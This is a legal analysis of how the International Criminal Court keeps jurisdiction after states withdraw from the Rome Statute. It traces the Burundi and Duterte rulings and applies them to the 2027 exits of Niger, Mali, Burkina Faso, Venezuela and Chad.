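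Heller's own argument was about the words "the Court", which the Statute sometimes uses for the whole institution and sometimes only for the judges. The exact phrase "under consideration by the Court" also appears in Article 95, on challenges to admissibility, where "the Court" clearly means the judges. If it means the same in Article 127, a matter is under consideration only once the Prosecutor has brought it to the judges. Heller thought this reading much stronger, though not certain. Manirakiza (2017), in *The ICC Post-Withdrawal Jurisdiction on Burundi*, agreed, and compared a state under preliminary examination to a "person of interest" whom the police have not yet accused of anything.

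Vasiliev reached the same result but considered these terms too elastic to settle the question. He distinguished between having jurisdiction and exercising it. The Court still had jurisdiction over Burundi's past crimes, he argued, but it was "dormant" until the Prosecutor asked the judges to authorise an investigation, which she could no longer do once Burundi had left. He also treated the preliminary examination as separate from that request, so continuing the first did not entitle her to make the second. Oddly, this means the Prosecutor could continue an examination that could not lead to an investigation unless something else changed, such as a referral by the Security Council.

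His argument also depends on an inference from Article 127(2). Because the article protects matters already under consideration, he inferred that withdrawal ends all others. That does not strictly follow, but the drafters would have had little reason to protect pending matters specifically if every past crime remained open to investigation forever.

Heller, Manirakiza and Vasiliev all accepted that a request filed before the exit would have been enough. Heller and Manirakiza assumed that Bensouda had not filed one, while Vasiliev allowed that she might have done so in secret. Publication of the decision on 9 November therefore settled the dispute about Burundi for most of them, but it did not show who was right about the law. Karnavas still argued afterwards, in *Burundi’s withdrawal from the ICC nixes ongoing OTP investigations*, that the withdrawal had ended the investigation because a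 state that leaves takes back the jurisdiction it gave the Court. This argument is hard to reconcile with the cooperation clause in Article 127(2).

### Nine years of investigation

The investigation has not yet led to a public case. The ICC's *Report on the activities of the International Criminal Court* (2025) lists no judicial developments for Burundi in the year to September 2025, and no arrest warrant appears to have become public since. But the Prosecutor's office still counted Burundi among 12 situations under investigation in December 2025, according to GICJ's *Resilient Justice*, and Ligue Iteka's *Rapport trimestriel d'analyse consolidé octobre décembre 2025* (2026) quotes the Deputy Prosecutor as saying the file "remains active".

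No warrants are public, but the ICC may have issued some under seal. It leaves confidential pre-trial work out of its annual report, and its judges sometimes keep warrants secret for years. They issued one for a Libyan suspect in November 2020 and unsealed it only in August 2025.

Burundi announced its refusal to cooperate the day after the decision became public, as Garowe Online's *Burundi rejects International Criminal Court war crimes investigation* reported. Nkurunziza died in 2020, but his party stayed in power, and in 2025 the Court was still reporting that the government did not cooperate. That year the UN Human Rights Council encouraged Burundi to reconsider its withdrawal and to honour its "legal obligation to cooperate fully" with the investigation, so it still considered the duty binding eight years after Burundi left. In October 2026 Burundi also rejected the renewal of the UN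 special rapporteur's mandate to monitor human rights there, according to Iwacu's *Le mandat du Rapporteur spécial sur les droits de l’homme au Burundi* (2026).

The Prosecutor's office has had to work with other states, UN bodies and civil society groups instead. It has had material to start from, as victims and their families had sent the Court more than 2,000 mandates before the investigation opened, according to SOS-Torture/Burundi's *Bulletin de Justice N 86 Octobre 2025* (2026). Janssens pointed out that if the judges issue warrants, every remaining member will have to arrest the suspects on its territory. But suspects who stay in Burundi will be safe for as long as its government refuses to surrender them.

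## What the Court must have begun before the exit date: the Philippines

The Court's judges authorised the Burundi investigation two days before Burundi left, but they authorised the Philippine investigation two and a half years after the Philippines left. On the exit date, 17 March 2019, the Court had only a preliminary examination open. It therefore had to decide whether an examination alone entitles it to continue after a state withdraws, a question lawyers had argued over in 2017.

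The examination concerned the "war on drugs" under President Rodrigo Duterte. The government acknowledged more than 6,200 deaths in anti-drug operations, and some estimates reach 30,000, according to Just Security's *The ICC Has Jurisdiction Over Rodrigo Duterte’s Drug War Crimes*. Bensouda announced the examination a little over five weeks before the Philippines gave notice of withdrawal.

| Date | Event |
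|---|---|
| 8 February 2018 | The Prosecutor announces a preliminary examination |
| 17 March 2018 | The Philippines gives notice of withdrawal |
| 17 March 2019 | The Philippines leaves |
| 24 May 2021 | The Prosecutor asks the judges to authorise an investigation |
| 15 September 2021 | The judges authorise it |
| 18 July 2023 | The appeals judges, by three to two, decline to rule on the effect of the withdrawal |
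| 23 October 2025 | A Pre-Trial Chamber rejects Duterte's challenge to jurisdiction |
| 22 April 2026 | The appeals judges confirm that decision |

Bensouda could have asked for authorisation at any time during the notice year, but she asked 26 months after it ended. The delay matters only if a state has to be a member when the Court exercises its jurisdiction, not just when the crimes take place. It would then end the case unless Article 127 preserves the Court's jurisdiction.

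### How the question stayed open until 2025

The judges who authorised the investigation in 2021 addressed withdrawal in two paragraphs, which appear in a footnote to the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Republic of the Philippines* (2023). They held that the Court kept jurisdiction over crimes from the period of Philippine membership. They repeated the Burundi decision's statement that the exercise of this jurisdiction has no time limit, "particularly since" the preliminary examination had begun before the withdrawal. The word "particularly" left it unclear whether the Court could exercise jurisdiction only because the examination had begun by then, or whether the examination merely strengthened the case for it.

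The Philippines took no part in those proceedings because Article 15 does not provide for the state to do so. Its first opportunity came afterwards, when it asked the Prosecutor to defer to the country's own investigations. He suspended his work, then sought permission to resume it, and a Pre-Trial Chamber agreed in January 2023. The government appealed, and its first argument was that the Court could no longer act because the Philippines had left.

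Three of the five appeals judges refused to consider that argument. In their view, the January decision was not a ruling on jurisdiction, because it only restated what the 2021 judges had found. The government had also failed to raise its withdrawal properly before the lower chamber, where it had relied on sovereignty and non-intervention. The three judges added that the Philippines had implicitly accepted the Court's jurisdiction by asking for a deferral.

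Bezhanishvili (2023), in *ICC Appeal Judgment on the Philippines*, thought this last point questionable because the government had not been able to object earlier. It is also odd to treat a request that the Court stand aside as acceptance of its authority. The other two judges, Marc Perrin de Brichambaut and Gocha Lordkipanidze, would have heard the argument and upheld it. A columnist who supported the investigation wrote in the Inquirer's *Why the ICC decision is a cause for concern* that "we won by the skin of our teeth". By the end of 2023, the only appeals judges to answer the question had sided with the Philippines.

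Duterte's lawyers built on that dissent when they challenged the Court's jurisdiction in May 2025, two months after his arrest. *ICC affirms jurisdiction over Duterte case* (De Guzman, 2025) reports that three pre-trial judges unanimously rejected the challenge that October. The judges agreed with the dissenters that a state must be a party when the Court exercises its jurisdiction. But they treated Article 127(2) as a *lex specialis*, a specific rule that takes priority over a general one, and held that it preserved the Court's jurisdiction because a preliminary examination was under way before the withdrawal took effect.

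Duterte appealed on four grounds. The appeals judges of the International Criminal Court rejected the first unanimously and the other three by majority, with Lordkipanidze dissenting.

### The rule that all five judges accepted

The defence mainly argued that Articles 12 and 127 serve different purposes and never conflict. Article 12(2), with its present-tense "are Parties", sets the conditions for opening an investigation. Article 127(2) deals with an investigation that is already open when a state leaves. On this view, an investigation that opens after the exit fails the test in Article 12, and Article 127(2) does not apply. The defence added that nothing in the drafting history suggests anyone meant Article 127(2) as an exception to Article 12.

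The prosecution argued much more broadly that Article 12(2) requires only that the state had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and that its present tense might be a drafting convenience or even an oversight. It said the drafters had no reason to let a state escape by leaving after the crimes but before the Court took them up. If this is right, the Court can pursue any crime from the period of membership without relying on Article 127(2).

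Just Security defended a similar reading by pointing to a case that Iran brought against the United States at the International Court of Justice in 2016, under a 1955 treaty. That treaty let the court hear disputes between the "High Contracting Parties", and the United States did not dispute that the phrase still covered it after it denounced the treaty. But Iran had sued before the denunciation, so the comparison fits Burundi, where the judges acted in time, much better than the Philippines.

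The defence replied with the good argument that the prosecution's theory would make the clause on matters already under consideration redundant.

None of the five judges accepted the prosecution's theory. They held that the relevant state must be a party when the Court exercises its jurisdiction. Article 12 was perhaps the hardest compromise in the negotiation, so the judges would not assume its wording was accidental. They also reasoned that the right to withdraw would not be effective if the Court could exercise its jurisdiction indefinitely over a state that had left.

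The judges also did not accept the defence's argument that the two articles should be read separately. They read them together because Article 127 determines when membership ends, and jurisdiction depends on membership. Withdrawal therefore does not stop the Court from pursuing matters already under its consideration. The judges saw no need to decide whether *lex specialis* was the right label for this.

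Duterte therefore lost the first ground, although the judges accepted much of his reading of the law. That is easy to miss because they rejected his entire appeal, but it may matter more to other departing states than the result.

The appeals judgment greatly narrows the Burundi passage of 2017, which set no time limit because the judges reasoned that withdrawal left a state's acceptance of jurisdiction intact. The appeals judges wrote that withdrawal revokes that acceptance. Without saying that the 2017 judges were wrong, they distinguished the Burundi case on the basis that its authorisation came before the exit and the earlier judges had not faced the same question. But the two statements of the law are consistent only for matters that the Court had opened before the exit, so only those matters remain free of a time limit.

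Suppose Philippine soldiers killed villagers in 2017 in an operation that had nothing to do with drugs. Nobody told the Prosecutor, and the evidence surfaced only in 2024. The Philippines was a member when the crime happened, so under the 2017 passage the Prosecutor could have opened an examination in 2024. Under the 2026 rule, the Prosecutor generally could not, because the Court did not have the killings under consideration on 17 March 2019. The Court would need some other basis to act, such as a Security Council referral.

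The answer would depend largely on how the judges defined the "matter". The defence complained that the lower chamber had described it sometimes as the Philippines situation and sometimes as the allegations of crimes committed there. The appeals judges replied that the meaning was clear in context, since the only issue was whether the examination counted. This was enough to decide Duterte's case, but it leaves open how far an examination of one set of crimes preserves jurisdiction over others in the same country. A Prosecutor could argue that the villagers' deaths belong to the same matter, but the 2021 authorisation is limited to the "war on drugs" campaign, which suggests that they do not.

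Another argument a future Prosecutor could make, though a weak one, is that the new rule was a side remark because the appeal would have failed under the prosecution's broader theory as well. The judges had specifically ordered further submissions on how Articles 12, 13 and 127 interact, and the one judge who dissented on the outcome agreed with the others on that question.

### Whether a preliminary examination is a "matter under consideration"

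Once the judges had decided that the state must normally still be a party, the case depended on whether Article 127(2) covered the 2018 preliminary examination. The lower chamber had started with the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines "matter" broadly enough to include the subject of a preliminary examination, and had noted that "any matter" is broader still. The defence argued that this reduced the term to a mere "concern" or "thought". The appeals judges found, with some justice, that this misrepresented the decision, which had given several reasons besides the dictionary definition.

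The defence had a better argument from the Statute's other language versions. All the official texts are equally authentic, and the French one has *affaires* where the English has "matter". In a French court, an *affaire* is usually a case. The Chinese text may also be narrower than the English. The defence proposed that, where one version could be read broadly or narrowly and another only narrowly, judges should adopt the narrow meaning.

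The majority found no legal basis for this. Article 33(4) of the Vienna Convention requires judges to choose the meaning that best reconciles the texts, in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Since the Statute's purpose is to end impunity for the gravest crimes, the majority preferred the broad meaning. This follows the wording of Article 33(4), but it makes the French and Chinese texts almost irrelevant, because a purpose stated so generally will favour the broader wording nearly every time.

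The defence's argument from the French wording also has a weakness. If only cases against identified suspects could survive a withdrawal, an authorised investigation with no identified suspects, such as the one in Burundi in 2017, would not count as a matter under consideration, a position that even the dissenting judge does not take.

The defence then argued that a preliminary examination is too informal to count, because no provision of the Statute governs how the Prosecutor conducts one, and the Prosecutor can open one at will and need not announce it. The majority replied that Article 15(6) mentions the preliminary examination by name. It also noted that the Prosecutor can gather information under Article 15 and ask a Pre-Trial Chamber for measures to do with testimony. If the information does not justify an investigation, the Prosecutor must tell those who supplied it. The majority also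 considered the examination a necessary step, because the Prosecutor cannot apply for authorisation to investigate without first reaching a conclusion.

This shows convincingly that a preliminary examination is a legal process and not just office practice, but not that every examination is substantial enough to keep a whole situation within the Court's reach. The majority wavered on that point, holding in one place that an examination "may qualify" as a matter under consideration and elsewhere that it does qualify. In applying the rule, the majority relied on four facts about the Philippine examination: Bensouda had opened it before the exit, she had announced it publicly, some of its steps had involved rulings by judges, and its results had led to the request for authorisation. The majority did not decide whether an examination without those features would be enough.

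The defence also made an argument similar to Vasiliev's about Burundi: even if Article 127(2) protected the examination, the Prosecutor could not go on to open an investigation. The majority replied that the two stages are parts of a single procedure, since the judges authorise an investigation on the basis of what the examination found. This is persuasive, and it avoids the oddity in Vasiliev's view.

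### The error of fact

Duterte won one argument outright, but it did not help him. The lower chamber had cited the Philippines' conduct after withdrawal in support of its ruling, in particular its request for a deferral and its surrender of Duterte. It treated this conduct as "subsequent practice", the Vienna Convention's term for conduct that shows how the parties to a treaty agree it should be read. The defence objected that this was the inconsistent conduct of a single state that was no longer a party, and that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr had often disputed the Court's jurisdiction.

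The appeals judges agreed that the Philippines' conduct did not support the lower chamber's conclusion. The country had insisted in the deferral request itself that the Court lacked jurisdiction, and its officials later said the same. The judges could not see how the lower chamber had reasonably reached its finding, so they held that it had made an error of fact.

An error counts on appeal only if the lower chamber would otherwise have reached a substantially different decision. Here the chamber had written that the Philippines' conduct only lent "further support" to an interpretation it had already reached from the treaty's text and purpose. Those reasons were enough on their own, so the decision stood.

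The finding is nonetheless useful to a former member that wants to help with one request without conceding that it is obliged to. It is also in tension with the 2023 ruling, in which the majority held that the same deferral request had implicitly accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The legal tests differ, but it is hard to see how a request that denied jurisdiction could have accepted it. Two of the three judges in the 2023 majority, Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza and Solomy Balungi Bossa, also sat in 2026.

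### Whether "the Court" includes the Prosecutor

The Prosecutor conducts preliminary examinations, so one can be under consideration "by the Court" only if that phrase includes the Prosecutor. Duterte's lawyers repeated Heller's argument from Article 95, where the same phrase plainly means the judges. They added that "the Court" meant the judges whenever the Statute paired it with a form of "consider", and they counted 52 references to "the Court" in the official texts that did not include the Prosecutor.

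The lower chamber had relied on Article 34, which lists the Office of the Prosecutor as one of the Court's four organs, and on the rest of the sentence in Article 127(2), which refers to "cooperation with the Court" in criminal investigations. The Prosecutor conducts those investigations and can ask states for help, so "the Court" must include the Prosecutor there. It would be strange if the term meant something else a few lines later.

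The defence replied that the part of the Statute on cooperation does not expressly let the Prosecutor make such requests. But Article 54 allows the Prosecutor to seek any state's cooperation, and the Court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence set out how the Prosecutor's requests reach governments. The majority also found provisions that describe the Prosecutor as considering something, including Article 15(6) on preliminary examinations. It dismissed the count of 52 references, reasoning that a word's most common meaning is not necessarily its meaning in a particular clause.

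The majority's answer on Article 95 was weak. It held that the lower chamber did not have to compare every provision that used the term, but this does not explain why an identical phrase should mean two different things. The argument from the sentence itself is stronger because it concerns the same clause and the same subject, a state's withdrawal. The majority was probably right on this ground, though the drafters could have avoided the dispute by writing "by the Prosecutor or a Chamber".

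### What the treaty's purpose permits

The lower chamber had also reasoned that letting a state escape by giving notice of withdrawal as soon as it learned that the Prosecutor was examining crimes on its territory would undermine the Statute's purpose. It found that the Philippines' decision to leave was directly related to the announcement of the examination.

The defence answered that the drafters had already dealt with that danger by making withdrawal take a year. It argued that Bensouda could have used the year to seek an investigation, and that the chamber should have asked her office why she had not. Instead, the defence said, the chamber had let a policy preference override the text because it disliked the Philippines' reasons for leaving.

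The majority of the International Criminal Court's appeals judges held that the lower chamber had reached its reading from the treaty's words and their context, then used the treaty's purpose to confirm it. The Philippines' motives were only an example of what Article 127 is meant to prevent. On the one-year notice period, the majority held that letting an examination continue past the exit date balanced the obligations states accept when they join against their ability to leave.

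Neither side could win this argument by relying only on the purpose of the notice year. The year shows that the drafters wanted to prevent sudden escapes, but not whether they thought a year was enough. The length of past examinations is more informative. Just Security pointed out that most last several years, and that the one on Afghanistan took ten. It also noted that some have been short, such as one on the Central African Republic that took about seven months in 2014. A panel of independent experts that the member states set up in 2019 recommended a two-year limit, with exceptions.

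Much of the delay comes from the Court's role as a fallback. The Prosecutor has to find out whether the state is dealing with the crimes itself, and sometimes waits to encourage it to do so. In the Philippine case, Bensouda's office was still following domestic proceedings and Senate hearings in 2019, and in 2020 it was also following a government panel reviewing deaths in police operations. A strict one-year limit would reward a departing government for announcing an inquiry and then conducting it slowly.

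Ochoa, in *A Not So Clean Break*, welcomed the ruling because it makes the threat of withdrawal less useful for pressuring the Prosecutor. Ochoa also thought it respected state consent, since the majority held that states join and leave in full knowledge of Article 127(2). This is true of the article's wording but less convincing about its meaning, on which specialists disagreed openly when Burundi left in 2017 and appeals judges still disagreed in 2026.

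### Lordkipanidze's dissent

Lordkipanidze (2026), in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze*, started from the rule, shared by all five judges, that a state must be a party when the Court exercises its jurisdiction. The important question is then when that exercise begins. He argued that when the Prosecutor acts without a referral, it has definitely begun once a Pre-Trial Chamber authorises an investigation. After a state has left, he reasoned, the Prosecutor can no longer start the process that brings the Court's jurisdiction into play, just as the state itself can no longer refer a situation to the Court.

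He accepted that a government might withdraw to protect people from prosecution, but thought the treaty addressed this by requiring a year's notice. In his view, a year is long enough for the Prosecutor to conduct an examination and request authorisation and for the judges to rule, and if the Court does not finish in that time, the state is entitled to have its withdrawal respected. Burundi supports his view, since the Prosecutor and the judges completed all of these steps within the notice year, apart from the early months of the examination.

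He also considered a preliminary examination too informal to preserve the Court's jurisdiction. Authorisation is required so that a judge reviews the Prosecutor's view of the evidence, which has not yet happened at that stage. If an examination were enough, the Prosecutor alone could decide that a state's withdrawal would not end the Court's power over past crimes. Because an examination has no deadline, the Prosecutor could also preserve that power indefinitely, which he thought would make Article 127 meaningless. He warned of "negative repercussions for the entire Court's system", presumably because states may hesitate to join a treaty they cannot reliably leave.

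The limits of the cooperation clause, which he pointed out, also give his position some support. On the majority's reading, the Court can open an investigation in a country that may have no duty to help it. Drafters who wanted such investigations would probably have provided for cooperation. The majority did not have to address this because the appeal concerned the Court's jurisdiction, not the Philippines' duties.

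Lordkipanidze's account also has weaknesses. The Prosecutor has a year from the notice of withdrawal, but less time to act on crimes committed during that year. Joel Butuyan, a lawyer for Philippine victims whom Just Security cites, raised the case of crimes committed a month before a state leaves. Under Lordkipanidze's rule, the Prosecutor would have to examine those crimes and obtain authorisation within that month, unless they fell within an investigation that was already open. The last weeks of membership would then be the safest time for a government to commit atrocities. Because the rule requires the judges' authorisation and not just the Prosecutor's request, a slow chamber could also block an investigation that the Prosecutor had requested in good time.

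One of his older arguments is also hard to reconcile with his vote in 2026. He repeated the 2023 dissent's argument that the treaty's final clauses, which include Article 127, cannot alter its rules on jurisdiction. Yet he agreed with the majority that Article 12(2) must be read together with Article 127(2), which sets the rules for a withdrawing state. If the two must be read together, Article 127's place among the final clauses is very weak evidence that it cannot affect jurisdiction.

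The table compares the views when the Prosecutor acts without a referral and the departed state's membership is the only basis for jurisdiction.

| What was open when the state left | Burundi passage of 2017, read literally | Majority in 2026 | Lordkipanidze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The Court can act | The Court cannot act | The Court cannot act |
| An unannounced preliminary examination | The Court can act | Unclear | The Court cannot act |
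| A public preliminary examination | The Court can act | The Court can act | The Court cannot act |
| A request for authorisation, not yet decided | The Court can act | The Court can act | The Court cannot act |
| An authorised investigation | The Court can act | The Court can act | The Court can act |

### Is there a "clear timeline"?

The majority insisted that its reading did not give the Court unlimited power over former members. It wrote that the Prosecutor must pursue examinations within a "clear timeline" and that states can withdraw within one.

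Under the majority's rule, a Prosecutor could open an examination the day before a state leaves and ask for authorisation twenty years later. The examination was under consideration on the exit date, so the withdrawal may not prejudice its continuation, and nothing in the Statute or the judgment sets a deadline that would rule out the request. Lordkipanidze and the defence would say that the state's right to withdraw means little if the Court can do this.

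The majority's reply therefore only partly answers the objection. Its rule sets a clear deadline for *opening* an examination, which is the day before the exit takes effect. A state that reaches that date with no examination or other matter open can be reasonably sure that the Court will not start one later on the basis of its past membership alone, an assurance the Burundi passage did not offer. But the rule sets no deadline for *finishing* an examination, which is what the objection was about. In the Philippine case, more than three years passed between the announcement of the examination and the request, most of them after the exit.

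Article 127(2) protects the "continued" consideration of a matter. That word could support a time limit, since an examination nobody has worked on for ten years has arguably not continued. The Prosecutor's duty to apply for authorisation once there is a reasonable basis for an investigation might also support one. But the majority did not develop either point into a time limit, and Article 15 gives a former member no way to force the Prosecutor to decide.

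Karnavas, in *This is a Test*, compared the exit date to a limitation period that the Prosecutor had missed. The comparison captures the state's interest in certainty, but it assumes that only a request for authorisation meets the deadline, which is the point in dispute. As early as 2023, Bezhanishvili saw problems with both positions. If only an authorised investigation counts, a government has an incentive to leave at the first sign of an examination. But a power over past crimes that never lapses is hard to reconcile with a system based on consent. Bezhanishvili suggested that more diligent preliminary examinations would ease the conflict, and this is probably the best practical answer unless Article 127 is amended.

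The majority's reading fits the text somewhat better, because "any matter" is wider than the wording of the cooperation clause. Lordkipanidze can reply that the cooperation clause covers the state's help and the other clause covers the Court's own work, so each has a purpose even if both begin with an authorised investigation. But he does not explain why the drafters would then have worded the two clauses differently. The majority would have done better to admit that the treaty sets no end date than to describe its reading as a clear timeline.

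The start of an examination can be as uncertain as its end. In *The Duterte Jurisdictional Judgment*, Karnavas imagines a Prosecutor who receives a report from a human rights group and tells staff to look into it. They open a file, download articles and videos, and circulate memos, but they contact no witnesses and announce nothing. The state gives notice of withdrawal the same day. Years later, the Prosecutor describes this work as a preliminary examination, and the state learns that its exit did not have the effect it expected.

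This could not have happened to the Philippines, which knew about the examination before it gave notice. A future defence lawyer could cite the majority's reliance on the public announcement to argue that an unannounced examination is not enough, but the majority did not require an announcement. Until the judges rule on a secret or barely active examination, a Prosecutor who wants to preserve jurisdiction over a departing state should formally open an examination, define its scope broadly and announce it before the exit date.

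## Applying the test to Niger, Mali, Burkina Faso, Venezuela and Chad

The Court's reach after a state leaves depends largely on which matters the Court has open on the day of exit. Niger, Mali, Burkina Faso, Venezuela and Chad will all leave in June and July 2027 unless they take back their notices, as Hungary did. The Court has an investigation open in only two of them, Mali and Venezuela.

The notice year starts when a state formally gives notice, not when it announces that it is leaving. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger declared in September 2025 that they were leaving "with immediate effect", which the treaty does not allow. The African Mirror noted reports that they had still not filed notices in January 2026. If they had filed in September 2025, they would have left by now. Their delay gave the Court about nine more months of jurisdiction over crimes in the three countries. Venezuela's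 national assembly voted to repeal the law ratifying the Statute in December 2025, seven months before the government gave notice. Chad announced its decision and gave notice on the same day.

The dates for four of the states come from the United Nations' official notifications (*Niger : Retrait*, *Mali*, *Burkina Faso* and *Chad*, all 2026). Venezuela's come from Amnesty International's *Venezuela* (2026).

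| State | Notice received | Exit takes effect | Open now | What survives if nothing else opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 18 June 2026 | 18 June 2027 | Nothing public | No new cases over crimes in Niger based on its past membership |
| Mali | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 | Investigation, since 2013 | The investigation, any cases from it, and Mali's duty to help |
| Burkina Faso | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 | Nothing public | Same as Niger |
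| Venezuela | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2027 | Investigation of crimes since 2014 | The investigation, any cases from it, and Venezuela's duty to help |
| Chad | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2027 | Nothing public on crimes in Chad | Same as Niger, plus a duty to help with the Darfur investigation |

All five will also still owe any unpaid contributions. Naoero (formerly Nauru) and Tajikistan have since given notice of withdrawal, according to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC* (2026).

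### Same membership, different exposure

The International Criminal Court's 2025 report lists Mali and Venezuela among the Court's 16 situations, but not Niger, Burkina Faso or Chad. The Court had three preliminary examinations open at the time. According to Chad's notice, which cites the Court's data, only the one on Nigeria remained by May 2026. Slides on the Prosecutor's office by Molitor (2026), dated June, also list Nigeria.

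Niger and Mali show how much this matters. Both have been members since the Statute entered into force on 1 July 2002, and they will leave six days apart. Suppose soldiers massacre villagers on each side of their shared border in March 2027. Both massacres would fall within the Court's jurisdiction. In Mali, the Prosecutor could add the killings to an investigation already open for 14 years and could still be pursuing them in 2035. In Niger, the Prosecutor would have until 17 June 2027 to open something, and after that the Court generally could not act.

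The difference starts with how the Prosecutor's office sorts the roughly 160 submissions it receives each day. Molitor's slides show that a submission about an open situation goes to the team already working on it, while one about any other country goes to a separate unit for preliminary examinations. A human rights group's report on killings in Niger would therefore go to that unit, and its arrival would not open an examination or investigation. Under the April 2026 ruling, it is doubtful that a report waiting there is a "matter under consideration".

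This makes some of the public reassurance about the withdrawals misleading. *ICC confirms Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger move to withdraw from Rome Statute* (The Eastleigh Voice) quotes a statement that withdrawal does not relieve a state of obligations from its time as a member. Mark Kersten wrote in *Under pressure from Washington, states are withdrawing from the ICC* (Justice in Conflict, 2026) that the Court will retain jurisdiction over Venezuela and Chad for the whole period of their membership. Both statements are correct, but the Court would be unable to use its jurisdiction over Chad.

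**Mali.** The Malian government of the time asked for the investigation, so the dispute over preliminary examinations does not arise. The Court could continue even on Judge Lordkipanidze's stricter view. It also has work left from a completed trial. Parliamentarians for Global Action included reparations in the Al Hassan case in its digest of the Court's work in early 2026.

The scope of the investigation is uncertain. According to Arab News' *Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announce exit from International Criminal Court*, it mainly concerns war crimes in Gao, Timbuktu and Kidal, northern regions that had fallen to militants. More recent allegations concern the army. In April 2025, UN experts said that Malian forces' alleged summary execution of several dozen civilians might amount to war crimes. A Prosecutor would say that this is all one conflict and one matter. Mali could answer that it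 asked the Court to investigate the militants' takeover of the north, not the conduct of a later government's soldiers. The Prosecutor probably has the better argument, because a referral covers all sides in a situation, but could avoid the dispute by announcing before 24 June 2027 that the investigation includes these crimes.

**Venezuela.** In 2020 the Prosecutor's office found a reasonable basis to believe that officials, soldiers and government supporters had committed crimes against humanity, as Internazionale's *Venezuela notifies UN of withdrawal from ICC, alleging ‘bias’* (2026) recounts. The investigation covers crackdowns on protesters since 2014. The Court closed its Caracas office in 2025 after talks with the government failed, and no public warrants have followed. Opinio Juris' *Venezuela's Firm and Unwavering Decision to Leave the International Criminal Court* (2026) describes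 the investigation as frozen. The withdrawal does not end the investigation, but if it stays inactive for years, suspects may argue that the Court has not "continued" its consideration of the matter.

Some crimes in Venezuela might still fall outside the existing investigation. US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro there in January 2026, while Venezuela was a member, so the Court has jurisdiction over any war crimes they committed in the operation. But an investigation into the repression of protesters would not obviously cover those crimes. If the Prosecutor opens nothing else before 24 July 2027, Venezuela's exit may protect US personnel more than Venezuelan officials. Kersten suggested that the Venezuelan government had possible warrants against both groups in mind.

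Opinio Juris also asks whether Venezuela's interim authorities, who took over after Maduro's capture, could validly give notice of withdrawal. A later government might argue that they could not, and that Venezuela therefore never left. Revoking the notice before it takes effect would be much safer, since the UN has no procedure for deciding which government was legitimate.

**Chad.** The Court's investigators do much of their work on Darfur in Chad, though the Court is not investigating crimes committed there. Kersten cites estimates that almost 900,000 people have fled from Darfur to Chad since 2023, and he fears that the Court will lose access to witnesses and victims. Legally, it should keep that access, because the cooperation clause in Article 127(2) covers any investigation in which the departing state had a duty to cooperate, wherever the crimes took place. Chad has had that duty for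 Darfur, so it will still have it after July 2027.

The same reading applies to every departing state, and it weakens one likely motive for leaving, which is to escape the duty to arrest suspects. In March 2026 the Court criticised Tajikistan for failing to arrest Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, when he visited in 2025. The Court's investigation in Ukraine began long before Tajikistan's exit, so the clause, read literally, would still require Tajikistan to arrest him if he visited in 2030.

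### The reasons given, and the US campaign

The three Sahel governments, all military juntas, gave similar reasons for withdrawing. Niger wrote that others had diverted the Court from its purpose and exploited it. Mali complained of "the exploitation of the Court for political purposes", and Burkina Faso called it "a selective and politicized tool". In their joint 2025 announcement, they had called the Court an instrument of "neocolonial repression". Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries' Withdrawal from ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) points out that none of them mentioned the growing condemnation of their own forces' atrocities.

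Chad made the most detailed case. It wrote that nine of the Court's 13 investigations concerned Africa, as did its only preliminary examination and six of its seven detainees. It also argued that African courts can now do this work themselves, citing the special chambers that tried Hissène Habré, Chad's former president. Its figures for investigations are doubtful, because the Court's 2025 report lists nine situations in Africa and seven elsewhere, while Chad's figures imply only four elsewhere. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) also notes that most of the early African investigations began because the countries concerned asked for them. The point about detainees is harder to answer. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Wave of Withdrawals and New US Campaign Threaten Victims' Access to Justice* replies that the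 Prosecutor has widened the Court's work well beyond Africa and has sought warrants against Russian and Israeli leaders.

Venezuela's foreign minister, Félix Plasencia, said that others had used the Court to deepen inequality between peoples and to disregard their right to self-determination.

The United States, which is not a member of the Court, wants member states to leave. On 13 July 2026 its secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign to take the Court apart "brick by brick, if necessary". JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) reports that he presented it as a choice of "sovereign states over globalism". In its announcement, reproduced in Human Rights Voices' *State Department Launches Campaign to Dismantle International Criminal Court's Threat* (2026), the State Department objects to the Court's claim of authority to prosecute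 and imprison American servicemen and officials. The Zoryan Institute's *Rubio's Threat to Dismantle the International Criminal Court Is Doomed to Fail* describes plans that include calling on states to withdraw and pressuring those that rely on US military protection. In October the United States announced sanctions on the Court itself, to take effect on 7 April 2027.

The Court called the sanctions an "assault" on the foundations of the international legal order. The Coalition, writing with more than 133 other organisations, said the campaign aimed to secure impunity for the United States and its allies.

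The US campaign's role in the withdrawals varies by country. It cannot explain the three Sahel notices, which came before it. *Kindred Spirits?* (Pohl, 2026) calls it "tempting" to combine the Sahel exits and the US pressure into one story of backlash, but the dates are a good reason not to. Chad is the clearest case of US influence. Its foreign minister said that an American official had asked the country on 23 July to reconsider its membership, and Chad gave notice four days later. The reasons for withdrawal that the UN circulated do not mention the request. Venezuela planned to leave before both the campaign and Maduro's capture, so US pressure may have affected the timing more than the decision.

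### What could still preserve jurisdiction

The Court still has several months to act on Niger, Burkina Faso and Chad. The same steps could cover crimes in Mali or Venezuela that may fall outside the existing investigations.

The quickest step is to open a new preliminary examination. Under the April 2026 ruling, a public examination would preserve the Court's power to continue after the state withdraws, but probably not the state's duty to cooperate.

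Another State Party could instead refer the situation, as six states in the Americas did with Venezuela in 2018. A referral is the stronger protection because the Court begins exercising jurisdiction while the state is still a member. If the Prosecutor then opened the investigation before the exit date, the duty to cooperate would survive as well. The obstacle is political, since a government that referred Chad now would be both accusing Chad's leaders and defying a US campaign against the Court.

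The last option is for the Prosecutor to seek authorisation for an investigation, as in Burundi. If the judges again took 50 days to decide, they would need a request about Niger by late April 2027. Before making it, the Prosecutor would have to complete an examination that has not publicly begun.

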